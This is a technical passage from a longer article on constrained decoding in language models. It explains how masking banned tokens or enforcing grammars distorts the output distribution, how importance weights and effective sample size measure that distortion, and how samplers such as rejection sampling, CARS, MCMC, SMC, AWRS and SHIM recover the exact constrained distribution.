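with both averages taken over the masked distribution. Neither part can lie outside the range from log h_min to log h_max, the logarithms of the lowest and highest h among the allowed tokens. The divergence is therefore at most log(h_max / h_min).

For the first step of the example, the bound is log 9, or 2.20 nats. The actual divergence is log 0.5 − (log 0.1 + log 0.9) / 2, or 0.51 nats. This bound is usually far too high, although Alpay and Senturk call their bounds sharp. When the highest h is nine times the lowest, the divergence can't exceed 0.57 nats, whatever the probabilities of the tokens. If every allowed token leaves at least a 95% chance of a clean ending, the bound is 0.05 nats but the true maximum is about 0.0003. The bound is close to the true maximum only when the ratio of the highest h to the lowest is enormous, which can happen with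 grammars.

Small errors at each step can add up in a long text, because the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole outputs is the sum of the one-step divergences, each averaged over the prefixes that the masked sampler produces.

### The price of the constraint and the price of masking

Some of the change in a model's output is unavoidable under any ban, and KL divergence makes it possible to separate this part from what masking adds. For a permitted output, p(y) equals P(permitted) × p*(y). Substituting this into the definition of KL(q‖p) gives:

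KL(q‖p) = log(1/P(permitted)) + KL(q‖p*)

In the example, grouping the stories by their opening, the left-hand side is

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.45) = 1.204 nats

On the right, the first term is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The second is

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.511 nats

and the two add up to 1.204.

The first term is the divergence that the constraint makes unavoidable. The same equation holds for any sampler that never produces the banned word, with that sampler's distribution in place of q. No such sampler can have a divergence below 0.693 nats, and only one that samples from p* reaches that minimum. The other 0.511 nats come from masking at each step instead of sampling from p*.

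Masking projects onto the nearest allowed distribution at each step, but these projections don't generally produce p*, the allowed distribution over whole outputs that is nearest to p.

The total is also easy to track during generation. It equals the sum of log(1/αₜ) over all steps, averaged over masked outputs. In the example, this is half of log 10 plus half of log(1/0.9), again 1.204 nats. Splitting the total into its two parts is harder because it requires P(permitted), which a single masked output doesn't provide.

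### Why grammars can be much worse

In the story example, masking made opening A five times as likely as it should have been. Even a very small grammar can distort the probabilities far more. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that accepts 17 five-digit binary strings: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through this grammar for a model that always writes five digits and gives 0 and 1 equal chances at each step. Without the grammar, every string has probability 1/32, so p* gives each of the 17 permitted strings probability 1/17.

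Masked sampling allows both digits at the first step and picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the grammar allows only zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The sequence formula gives the same result: the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, the allowed mass is 1 at every step, so its probability stays at 1/32.

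After a first digit of 0, the unmodified model has a 1/16 chance of producing a permitted string, and after a 1 it is certain to produce one. A first digit of 0 should therefore be 16 times less likely than a 1, but masking leaves the two equally likely. Restricting the model to permitted strings requires a divergence of log(32/17), or 0.63 nats, from its original distribution, and masking adds another 0.75 nats.

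Park and colleagues tested the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B by asking it for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without the mask, about 90% of its answers did, but with the mask only 30% did, because masking led the model into a part of the grammar where no string ends with a 1. In the probabilities they use as an illustration, the unmodified model would write 00000 and stop there about once in five billion attempts, but the masked sampler produces that string about half the time.

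Even a mild imbalance can change the distribution. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) consider strings of three binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. The three permitted strings should be equally likely, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. This happens because masking leaves 0 and 1 equally likely as the first digit, even though two permitted strings begin with 0 and only one begins with 1.

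Nie and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. Without masking, the model would produce a valid string about once in ten million attempts. The total variation distance between q and p* was 0.996, where 1 would mean no overlap. The paper also reports a distance of 0.42 for the same set of strings, so the grammar alone probably doesn't determine the size of the gap. For JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

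In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, which saves time. Engineers call this lossless because the accepted tokens follow the large model's distribution exactly. With a mask in place, however, speculative decoding reproduces q rather than p*. In the same paper's 33 tests across four families of models, the samples stayed within 0.007 of q in total variation distance, even where q was very far from p*.

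A grammar can also prevent the output from ending properly. Dang and colleagues point out that a masked sampler can open one brace after another when writing JSON. Each brace is legal because some longer text could still close them all, but the output may reach its length limit first. In a test on function calls (structured requests from a model to other software) with a limit of 128 tokens, nearly 5% of the JSON outputs were invalid, even though the sampler developed four candidate texts at a time. The formula for q(y) leaves out such failures because it assumes that the sampler always finishes.

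### What happens with a fixed list of words

When the list of banned tokens is fixed, the text can almost always continue in some reasonable way. The sampler rarely reaches a point like the first 0 in the five-digit grammar, after which the grammar allows only one string.

If the banned word is rare, the distortion is usually small. Suppose the model would finish without the word at least 95% of the time, whatever it has written so far. Then h always lies between 0.95 and 1, so the error at each step is small.

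Masking can still distort the distribution over whole outputs when the list of banned tokens is fixed. If "pot" is banned, a recipe for pasta is less likely to avoid the banned word than a recipe for salad, because pasta will probably need a pot. Masked sampling still picks pasta as often as before and then has to describe the cooking without the word, whereas sampling from p* would pick salad more often.

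Masking can also produce texts with a different average length from those under p*. Suppose that at every step a model ends its text with a probability of 1% and writes a banned token with a probability of 1%. Without the ban, its texts average 100 tokens, counting the end token. Masking raises the chance of ending only to 0.01 / 0.99, which lowers the average to 99 tokens. Under p* the average falls to 50, because longer texts have more chances to contain a banned token, so discarding the texts that contain one removes mostly long ones. In terms of h, a text that ends now is certain to satisfy the ban, while one that continues with any other allowed token has only a 50% chance.

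A single banned token would rarely have a 1% chance at every step, though a long list of banned words might reach that in total. At 0.1%, the average length under p* is 91 tokens. Most people who ban a word presumably don't want shorter texts, so the masked distribution may suit them better than p* here.

Sampling comes closer to a real dead end when words span several tokens. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masked sampling produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which were short enough to be allowed, but then couldn't complete the words. One output split "inflation" into "infl- ation". Latitude had the same problem with " par". When Lew and colleagues used a method that approximates p*, the model wrote about the Fed buying debt, using only short words.

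### Who noticed the problem first

The earliest clear account of this effect in work on constrained generation seems to come from music. *Finite-Length Markov Processes with Constraints* (Pachet, Roy and Barbieri, 2011) described how to make a program improvise melodies in a given style while obeying a rule, such as ending on a particular note. The program was a Markov model, in which the chance of each note depends only on the note before it.

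In an example from Pachet and colleagues, a model writes four-note melodies using C, D and E, and the last note must be a D. Without the constraint, the model produces CCCD twice as often as CDCD. Pachet and colleagues then used masked sampling, setting the probabilities of forbidden notes to zero and rescaling each step separately. The probabilities of the two melodies became 1/6 and 1/16, which made CCCD about 2.7 times as likely as CDCD.

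They solved this by working backwards from the last note. For each note at each position, they calculated h, the probability of reaching a permitted ending, and used it to adjust the probability of each step. The two melodies then had probabilities of 12/77 and 6/77, which restored the ratio of two to one. This is easy for a Markov model because h depends only on the latest note and the number of notes left, so a small table can hold every value. But a language model's next token depends on all the text so far, and no table could cover every possible text.

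In an example from Pachet and colleagues, the correction raised the chance of opening on a C only from 0.5 to 0.506. They suggested that users might skip it in practice so that they could handle more kinds of rules.

Researchers in language generation used the correct rule before they wrote much about the problem with masks. The rule multiplies the model's probability by the chance of meeting the constraint. Zhang, Dang and colleagues trace this form to FUDGE (2021) and NADO (2022), which trained a second model to estimate that chance. In June 2023, Lew and colleagues stated the problem directly for large language models, describing masks and logit biases as local methods that can get stuck and contrasting them with conditioning on the constraint as a whole.

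Pachet and colleagues described this distortion and solved it for melodies in 2011, and Lew and colleagues described it in 2023. Park and colleagues gave it much of its current visibility in 2024, with the five-digit grammar and the name "grammar-aligned decoding" for the task of sampling from p*. They presented the distortion as a new problem introduced by structured decoding, and it may have been new to many people who built grammar tools.

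## How much does the distortion vary, and how can it be measured?

The product of a permitted output's allowed masses is its importance weight, the factor by which a masked sample must count to stand for a sample from p*:

w(y) = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ = p(y | x) / q(y | x)

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out that the sampler already adds up the allowed probabilities at each step to rescale them, so it only needs to multiply these sums together to get the weight.

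### What the average weight means

The average weight of masked outputs equals the compliance rate, P(permitted), which is the probability that the unmodified model obeys the ban. Each output y has weight p(y) / q(y) and occurs with probability q(y), so it contributes p(y) to the average. Summing p(y) over all permitted outputs gives P(permitted).

In the example with two openings, masked stories have a weight of 0.1 after "Once upon a" and 0.9 after "It was a". The average weight is 0.5, which matches the compliance rate. Lipkin and colleagues show that dividing a weight by this average gives p*(y) / q(y), which here is 0.2 for the first opening and 1.8 for the second.

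Weights can be small without any distortion. Suppose a model begins 99% of its replies with "Certainly", never uses the word later, and a user bans it. Every masked reply then has a weight of 0.01. The average is also 0.01, so p* and q are identical. The ban moves the model 4.6 nats from its original distribution, but any method of enforcing the ban would have to move it at least that far.

The very low allowed masses at the start of Reddy and colleagues' algebra example also cancel out, because every output has to begin with the same brace, quotation marks and field name and so has the same masses there. The model more likely answers 27 instead of 14 because it had to answer without any working, so sampling from p* would probably not help much.

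### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights are. For N masked outputs it is:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is N. With the two openings, the average weight is 0.5 and the average squared weight is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, so the effective sample size is 0.25 / 0.41, or 61% of N. A thousand masked stories are therefore equivalent to about 610 stories sampled from p*.

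The formula's figure for how much masked stories are worth is only approximate, because the true figure depends on what is being estimated. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula comes from several approximations that remove this dependence. For example, suppose we want to estimate the share of permitted stories that begin with "Once upon a". Masking produces far more of these than p* does, which helps when the share is small. After weighting, a large set of masked stories estimates the share about as precisely as 2.8 times as many stories from p*. The formula still gives 61%, and it can never give more than 100%.

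The compliance rate limits how large the distortion can be. No weight exceeds 1, so the average squared weight can't exceed the average weight, and the effective sample size as a share of N is at least the compliance rate. Masking also never makes a permitted output less likely, so q(y) is at least p(y), which equals P(permitted) × p*(y). The probability of any event under q therefore differs from its probability under p* by at most 1 − P(permitted). If 99% of the unmodified model's outputs comply with a ban, these probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

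### Why length makes it worse

If a long text involves ten independent choices like the one between the two openings, its average weight and average squared weight are each the product of the averages for the ten choices. The effective sample size is therefore 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, of the number of samples, so a thousand texts have an effective sample size of about seven. The weights range from 0.35 for a text that takes the safer option every time to one ten-billionth for a text that never does.

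The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, when researchers use one strategy's decisions to evaluate another. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named it the "curse of horizon". It also affects the training of language models. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics using answers from copies of the model that were up to ten updates old, with importance weights to correct for the difference. The effective sample size collapsed as a few answers dominated each update, and accuracy then dropped sharply.

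A long text adds little distortion if the options at each choice carry nearly the same risk. Suppose a text involves a thousand choices, each between two equally likely options, one with a 1% risk of the banned word and the other with a 3% risk. The unmodified model would avoid the word throughout the text only about twice in a billion attempts, but the effective sample size would be 90%. The table compares this example with the others. In Lipkin and colleagues' example, a model writes two letters, and the second must be "a". The model starts with "a" 90% of the time, but then has only a 1% chance of writing "a" second, compared with 99% after "b".

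| Example | Compliance rate | Worth of 1,000 masked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" banned as the first word | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| a thousand choices between risks of 1% and 3% | 0.000000002 | 901 |
| the two openings | 0.5 | 610 |
| the five-digit grammar | 0.53 | 562 |
| two letters, the second an "a" | 0.11 | 119 |
| ten choices like the two openings | 0.001 | 7 |

The effective sample size can overstate how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that weighted estimates typically become reliable at around exp(KL(p*‖q)) samples. This divergence has p* first, the reverse of the one in the previous section. One of their examples matches repeated choices between the two openings. For ten choices the threshold is about 40 texts, while the formula for effective sample size implies that it takes 141 texts to match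 a single text from p*. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two differ because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so rare large weights matter less than they do in a variance. With a hundred choices, however, the threshold is about 10¹⁶ texts, which is too many to generate.

### Three things called variance

Someone who asks whether a ban increases "variance" may mean the spread of the weights, the diversity of the outputs or the variation in their quality. A ban can affect any one of these without affecting the others.

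Without a ban every weight is 1, so a ban can only increase the spread of the weights or leave it at zero.

Banning tokens can raise or lower diversity, which is commonly measured by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. For k equally likely options, this is log k. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. Banning the most likely word raises the entropy from 0.56 to 2.30 nats, because the ten others are now equally likely. If four words are equally likely and the user bans two, the entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats. In both cases, if the output ends after this word, all masked outputs have the same weight, so the ban changes diversity without distorting the odds. In the example with two openings, the ban leaves the openings exactly as diverse as before, even though their weights differ.

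More diversity is sometimes undesirable. In Reddy and colleagues' algebra example, the model under the format constraint spread its probability over several numbers, assigning 0.46 to the wrong answer, 27. When it could first write a draft without the constraint, it assigned nearly all the probability to 14.

A ban can change how much quality varies between prompts and between runs on the same prompt. Banning "pot" might make pasta recipes worse without affecting salad recipes, which would increase the variation between prompts. But if a model usually answers Korean questions well and occasionally slips into Chinese, banning Chinese characters may remove its worst answers and make quality more consistent. The weights contain no information about these changes, so measuring them requires scoring several runs per prompt, with and without the ban, and comparing the variation within each prompt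 and between the prompts' averages.

### Measuring the effect of a real ban list

The following procedure works for a list of words or a grammar.

1. Collect prompts from real use and generate a few hundred masked outputs for each, at the usual temperature but with top_p and similar settings off. If the sampler truncates after the ban, the product of allowed masses no longer gives the correct weight.
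2. At every step, before the mask takes effect, add up the probabilities of the banned tokens and log the total. The allowed mass α is one minus this total. If the total is very close to 1, add up the allowed tokens instead, because the subtraction would leave mostly rounding error.
3. Add up log α over each output to get the logarithm of its weight.
4. List the steps with the lowest α, along with the preceding text and the most likely banned token.
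5. Run the unmodified model on the same prompts, with the same length limit, and count how many outputs obey the ban. Use the same token rule as the mask, since the model may spell a banned word with other tokens.
6. Compute the effective sample size for each prompt separately. Subtracting the largest log weight from all of them before exponentiating avoids numbers too small for the computer and doesn't change the result.

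Dividing the sum in step 3 by the number of tokens would be a mistake, even though it would stop long outputs from getting tiny weights. *VESPO* (2026) criticises a training method that does this, because two outputs of different lengths can then get the same weight when their true weights differ. Pooling the prompts in step 6 would also be a mistake, because a pasta prompt and a salad prompt have different compliance rates, so the pooled weights would vary even if masking distorted neither.

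If an output reaches the length limit, its weight should be zero when the cutoff breaks the required format, as with the unfinished JSON objects that Dang and colleagues describe. A story cut off at the limit keeps its weight if it contains no banned words.

If nearly all unmodified outputs contain no banned tokens, the distortion is small and there is little more to check. For example, if none of 300 sampled outputs contains a banned token, the true rate of violations is very probably at most 1%. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly proves that the bound on the error remaining after its own correction method shrinks to zero as the model's rate of invalid outputs approaches zero.

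A low compliance rate with a high effective sample size means that the ban takes effect often, but to about the same degree in every output. The odds between outputs are then nearly right, but their quality may still have suffered, for example if the banned word was the correct answer.

If the effective sample size is low, the next step is to check what the outputs with the smallest weights have in common, because masking produces too many of them. For the ban on "pot", they would probably be pasta recipes. The list from step 4 then shows where the model gave the word a high probability, although the token choice that led there may have come much earlier. The logs also give the distortion from masking in nats, KL(q‖p*), which is the logarithm of the average weight minus the average log weight.

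### When the estimates fail

These estimates can look best when they are most wrong. In the two-letter example, ten masked outputs have a 35% chance of all starting with "a", in which case the sample misses the outputs that make up 92% of p*. The weights are then all 0.01, so the formula gives the maximum effective sample size of ten, when the true figure is closer to one.

Long texts make this more likely. With ten choices like the two openings, texts that take the safer option every time make up 35% of p* but only one in 1,024 masked outputs, so a hundred masked outputs will usually include none. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact variance of the weights rises from about 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64, but the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower at 64 steps than at 32.

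Step 5 provides a check because it doesn't rely on masked outputs. In the two-letter example, the compliance rate estimated from the ten masked outputs is 1%, but about 11% of unmodified outputs follow the rule. If a gap like this is too large to be chance, the masked sample is missing high-weight outputs. The check is useless when the unmodified model almost never produces outputs that follow the rule, as with many grammars.

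Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another check, dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights. If this ratio averages less than about 0.01 over repeated samples, the sample is probably large enough. In their example of how the check can fail, one masked output in a million has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of one millionth. The rare output accounts for half of p*, but a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it and pass the check. The effective sample size would also be high in this case, so a high value is less reliable evidence than a low one.

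### What the software must expose

The procedure requires one number per step, the total probability of the banned tokens before masking. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library can return both unprocessed "logits" and processed "scores". The total must be computed from the logits, because the scores already include the ban. Storing all the logits for a thousand tokens takes about 400 megabytes with a vocabulary of 100,000, so it is better to compute the total at each step and then discard them.

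vLLM returns at most 20 token probabilities per step by default. A thread on its forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, explains that the operator can raise this limit to the whole vocabulary, but that generation then becomes much slower. For a short list of words, 20 may be enough, since a banned token outside the top 20 can't be more likely than the twentieth. Since these figures leave out the temperature, as another thread, *How to get probs directly*, confirms, they don't give the right α at any temperature other than 1 without a correction that needs the whole vocabulary.

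Lipkin and colleagues' method can estimate α even when an interface returns no probabilities, as long as it can continue any given text. The method samples next tokens from the unmodified model until two allowed ones have come up, then estimates α as 1/(b + 1), where b is the number of banned draws. This estimate is correct on average, but the same formula is biased if sampling stops at the first allowed token.

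OpenAI's reasoning models don't return token probabilities while reasoning is on, but a developer can still run the model without the ban and count how often it breaks the rule. That rate is an upper limit on how far masking could distort any probability, though the limit is too loose to be useful if the model breaks the rule most of the time.

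## Which methods recover the exact conditional distribution, and at what cost?

The most direct way to sample from p* is to run the unmodified model and start again whenever the finished text contains a banned word. This is rejection sampling applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens. It is exact, and it works even with a closed model that returns no probabilities, because it needs only the finished text.

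### The cost of discarding whole outputs

Rejection takes 1/P(permitted) attempts on average. In the example with two openings, the compliance rate is 50%, so the average is two attempts, and five are enough 97% of the time. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, the average is 1,000 attempts, and about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each text is 500 tokens long, the model generates 500,000 tokens on average for one usable text.

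The sampler can reduce this work, without affecting the result, by abandoning a text as soon as a banned word appears. If each of the 500 tokens carries the same risk, failed attempts end after about 72 tokens on average, and the total falls to about 73,000 tokens.

Such low rates are common with grammars. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs fitted their grammar, so rejection sampling would need about 250 attempts per valid file.

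Masking first doesn't reduce the number of attempts. Because an importance weight is always between 0 and 1, a sampler could generate masked outputs and keep each with a probability equal to its weight. This method is also exact. In the example, it would keep 10% of the masked stories with opening A and 90% of those with opening B, or half overall. This equals the compliance rate because the average weight always equals P(permitted). To do better, a method has to reuse information from earlier attempts, estimate the survival probability in some other way, or accept an approximation.

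### Learning from earlier attempts

Suppose the first attempt in the example begins "Once upon a time". Plain rejection discards the story and may well write the same opening again. An adaptive sampler records that "time" is banned after opening A. As far as it knows, a story now has a 0.1 chance of surviving after A and a chance of 1 after B, where it hasn't seen any failures yet. On the next attempt, it picks A with a probability of

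0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

This is the correct rule for each step, except that it uses an upper bound in place of the true survival probability h. Because the bound may be too high, the sampler still checks every text and discards those that fail. It now keeps 91% of texts, up from 50%, and these still split 10/90 between A and B.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a sampler that gets more information from each attempt. At every step, CARS uses the grammar checker to find all the tokens that would have broken the rule, and it records them even when the attempt succeeds. If the first story begins "Once upon a midnight", CARS still records that "time" is banned after "Once upon a". In the paper's example, a grammar for sums of zeros and ones, CARS rules out about seven times as much probability after a single failed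 attempt as it would by recording the failure alone. CARS remains exact throughout, and its success rate never falls.

With Llama-3.1-8B, CARS needed 183 attempts on average to find 100 valid molecules of a required type, while plain rejection needed 793. For SQL, CARS needed 1.11 attempts per query and plain rejection needed 2.06. On a test that required XML files with certain declarations, CARS found 100 valid files in 440 attempts, while plain rejection failed to find that many in 2,000.

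On one SQLite task, CARS couldn't find 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts with any of the smaller models. Parys and colleagues explain that it struggles when the invalid texts don't share a beginning. For example, if the rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of possible 19-token openings.

An earlier method by Park and colleagues, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), uses similar upper bounds but masks banned tokens instead of discarding texts. Every attempt therefore gives a permitted output, but the odds are wrong until the bounds are accurate, and they can get worse at first. If the first masked story begins with B, ASAp lowers its bound for B to 0.9 and leaves the bound for A at 1. It then picks A 53% of the time, compared with 50% under plain masking and the correct 10%. Once ASAp has sampled both openings,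 its bounds are exact.

Park and colleagues prove that ASAp converges to p* as the number of outputs grows. They tested it with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 outputs for each, and compared an average over the outputs with its correct value. On 15 problems about string-handling programs, ASAp reduced the total squared error from 2.26 under masking to 1.24. On 15 problems about bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of binary digits), the error fell from 1.85 to 0.80. On the other six, which involved sentence parsing, the error rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.16. They acknowledge that convergence is slow, and on some problems the KL divergence had barely improved after 2,000 outputs.

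### Rewriting a permitted output

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one masked output and repeatedly considers replacing it. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the sampler cuts the text at some point, rewrites the rest with the mask on, and then decides whether to keep the new version. The simplest variant always cuts at the very beginning, so it writes an entirely new text. It replaces the current text y with the new text y′ with probability

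min(1, w(y′) / w(y))

where w is the importance weight.

In the example, a story with opening A has weight 0.1 and one with opening B has weight 0.9. The sampler always accepts a proposed change from A to B, but accepts one from B to A only one time in nine. The first story begins with A half the time. The share of A falls to 28% after one step, 18% after two, and 11% after five, close to the correct 10%.

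Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.44, which is 1 − P(permitted) / w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. If P(permitted) is 0.1% and the largest weight is near 1, the error shrinks by only about a thousandth per step, so this variant is no faster than rejection. If all the weights are equal, the first masked output is already a sample from p*.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution gets steadily closer to p*, provided the sampler sometimes cuts at the beginning. They tested three variants with Llama-3.1-8B on the kinds of problems Park and colleagues used. The table gives the average factor by which ten steps reduced the KL divergence, compared with masking and with ten steps of ASAp.

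| Where the sampler cuts | Compared with masking | Compared with ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| always at the beginning | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| more often where the model is uncertain | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| at any position, with equal chances | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Starting afresh worked best, even though it keeps nothing from the previous text. This may be because the distortion often comes from early choices. If the sampler cuts a story after "Once upon a", it can change only what follows.

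According to the paper's formula, these figures measure divergence from p, not p*, so they include a part that no sampler can remove. The distortion itself may therefore have fallen by larger factors than the table shows, although estimates from 100 runs are noisy.

The main problem is deciding when to stop. In practice, nobody knows the correct share of A, and the text after ten steps looks much like the text after two. Ten steps also require generating up to ten extra outputs for each one returned.

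### Carrying several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several unfinished texts, called particles, in parallel and drops the unpromising ones along the way. Lew and colleagues used it for their ban on long words.

Suppose the sampler has ten particles, five with opening A and five with opening B. At the next step the mask removes "time", and the allowed mass is 0.1 for each A particle and 0.9 for each B particle. These become the particles' weights, which total 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5. The sampler then draws ten particles from the existing ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each A particle has a 2% chance on each draw and each B particle has an 18% chance, so on average the new set has one A and nine Bs. All ten then get the same weight, 0.5, and the model continues generating.

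Weighting only the finished texts would also correct the odds, but only after the model had written five complete stories with opening A. Loula and colleagues found that SMC did better than methods that apply the constraints only at the end, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles, on tasks that included data-science code and molecule design.

SMC's result is exact only in the limit of many particles. If the openings are drawn at random and the sampler returns one story, that story begins with A 30% of the time with two particles and 12% with ten. The estimate of P(permitted) that SMC computes from the weights is correct on average even with few particles.

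Resampling also creates copies. The nine B particles come from at most five originals, so some of the finished stories will share their first words, and the ten stories from one run are not independent samples. Lew and colleagues reduce this problem by trying several continuations of each particle and then resampling without replacement. Their software also stores the network's calculations for shared beginnings to avoid repeating them.

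Beam search also keeps several unfinished texts, but it searches for the single most probable output. This favours short texts, because the probability of a long answer is divided among a huge number of possible wordings. In an example from Lew and colleagues, a wide beam search completes "The Fed says" with just "no", which the model itself would generate about eight times in a million.

SMC can also combine the weights with other scores, such as whether unfinished code runs without errors, but a misleading score can make it drop good texts. On the Gloss test in *GrammarRL* (2026), ten-particle SMC with such a task-specific score reached 0.236, while always taking the most likely permitted token reached 0.339. Another method corrected ten finished outputs for the effect of masking and also scored them by how well they predicted the original input. It did not do meaningfully better than always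 taking the most likely permitted token. Because both methods used an extra score, their results aren't evidence about p* itself.

### Weights without checking every token

SMC needs the allowed mass α at every step, and computing it exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary. This is fast for a list of banned words but slow if each check runs a program. Lipkin and colleagues showed that the weights only need to be correct on average, so the sampler can use an estimate of α.

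Their method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), uses the version of redrawing in which rejected tokens can't come up again. After finding an allowed token, it continues drawing until it finds one again, which may be the same. The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

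After opening A, "time" has a probability of 0.9 and the true α is 0.1. There are three possible cases:

- The sampler draws "time" first, with probability 0.9, and the estimate is (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05.
- It draws an allowed word first and "time" second, with probability 0.1 × 0.9, and the estimate is 1/2.
- It draws allowed words both times, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and the estimate is 1.

The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1, which is the correct value. Individual estimates can be far off, but their average is exactly right for any model and any rule.

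AWRS typically checks only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, checking the whole vocabulary took 6.9 seconds per text, while drawing tokens until one fitted took 0.13 seconds. On its own, AWRS only makes masked sampling faster. To approximate p*, it has to run inside SMC. With five particles, this took between 2.6 and 5 times as long as generating a single text, depending on the task.

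Whether that extra computation is worthwhile depends on the compliance rate. Lipkin and colleagues also tested a limited form of rejection that generates ten unconstrained texts and keeps the valid ones. On SQL queries, Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.0% of the time with this method, taking 2.8 seconds per question. AWRS with five particles was right 60.8% of the time and took 5.3 seconds, but the difference in accuracy was well within the margin of error. Valid answers were much rarer when the task was to describe an agent's goal in a planning language. There, rejection reached 21% accuracy in 4.6 seconds, while AWRS reached 53% in 2.6 seconds.

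DISC (dynamic importance sampling for constrained decoding), by Ye and colleagues, also uses importance weights to correct masked outputs. They designed it for tasks in which the model must pick from a fixed set, such as a catalogue of products or documents. It checks candidates in parallel on the GPU. It is unbiased only asymptotically, and its guarantee is strongest when the model produces few invalid outputs and so needs the least correction.

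### Estimating the survival probability in advance

MCMC and SMC correct bad choices after the sampler has made them. A sampler that estimated h beforehand would make fewer bad choices, even with a rough estimate. Suppose a small model estimated h as 0.2 after opening A and 0.8 after opening B, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. A sampler using these estimates in the correct rule would begin 20% of stories with A, and its divergence from p* would be 0.04 nats, compared with 0.51 under masking.

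Dang and colleagues get their estimate from a hidden Markov model, which produces text by moving between a fixed number of hidden states and emitting a token from each. They train it on two million samples to imitate the large model. They combine it with a finite automaton, which reads the text token by token and keeps track of the constraint. For each pair of a hidden state and an automaton state, they work backwards from the length limit to calculate the chance of a permitted ending. Pachet and colleagues used the same calculation for melodies, with a melody model in place of the hidden Markov model.

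The sampler blends these estimates with the large model's own probabilities and uses the result inside SMC. The weights correct for errors in the estimates, so the method still converges to p* as the number of particles grows. Without that correction, the estimates may not help. On SQL queries, look-ahead was less accurate than masking with one particle (56.2% versus 59.8%) but more accurate with eight (69.1% versus 67.2%).

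On function calls with Llama-3.1-8B, four particles with look-ahead reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for 16 particles with masking. But look-ahead used a hidden Markov model with 16,384 states, which made generation 10.2 times slower than without a constraint, while masking made it only 1.08 times slower. If running time grows in proportion to the number of particles, four particles with look-ahead take more than twice as long as 16 with masking. A hidden Markov model with 1,024 states slowed generation by a factor of 3.1 and, with 16 particles, was nearly as accurate as the larger one. Training took two to five hours of processor time on an H100 graphics card.

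Dang and colleagues also describe a faster version that uses only the automaton. It bans any token after which no valid text could fit within the length limit, which prevents unfinished JSON objects and makes generation only 1.10 times slower. But like an ordinary mask, it doesn't account for how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending.

SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, uses a much smaller model. Software that enforces a grammar already tracks the text's position in the grammar (the parser state) and the partly written symbol (the lexer state). SHIM estimates h from these two states and the candidate token. To train it, Özgü and colleagues generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs and label each token by whether its finished output was valid. They then fit a logistic regression or a small neural network, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of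 its estimate to the logit of each allowed token.

SHIM was tested with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions. The table shows the average KL divergence from p* and the average time per output.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.03 | 3.64 |

SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and its divergence was 4 to 5 times lower. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that led to needlessly long outputs. It did better than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. In a second test, it did better on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth, which had to combine two tables.

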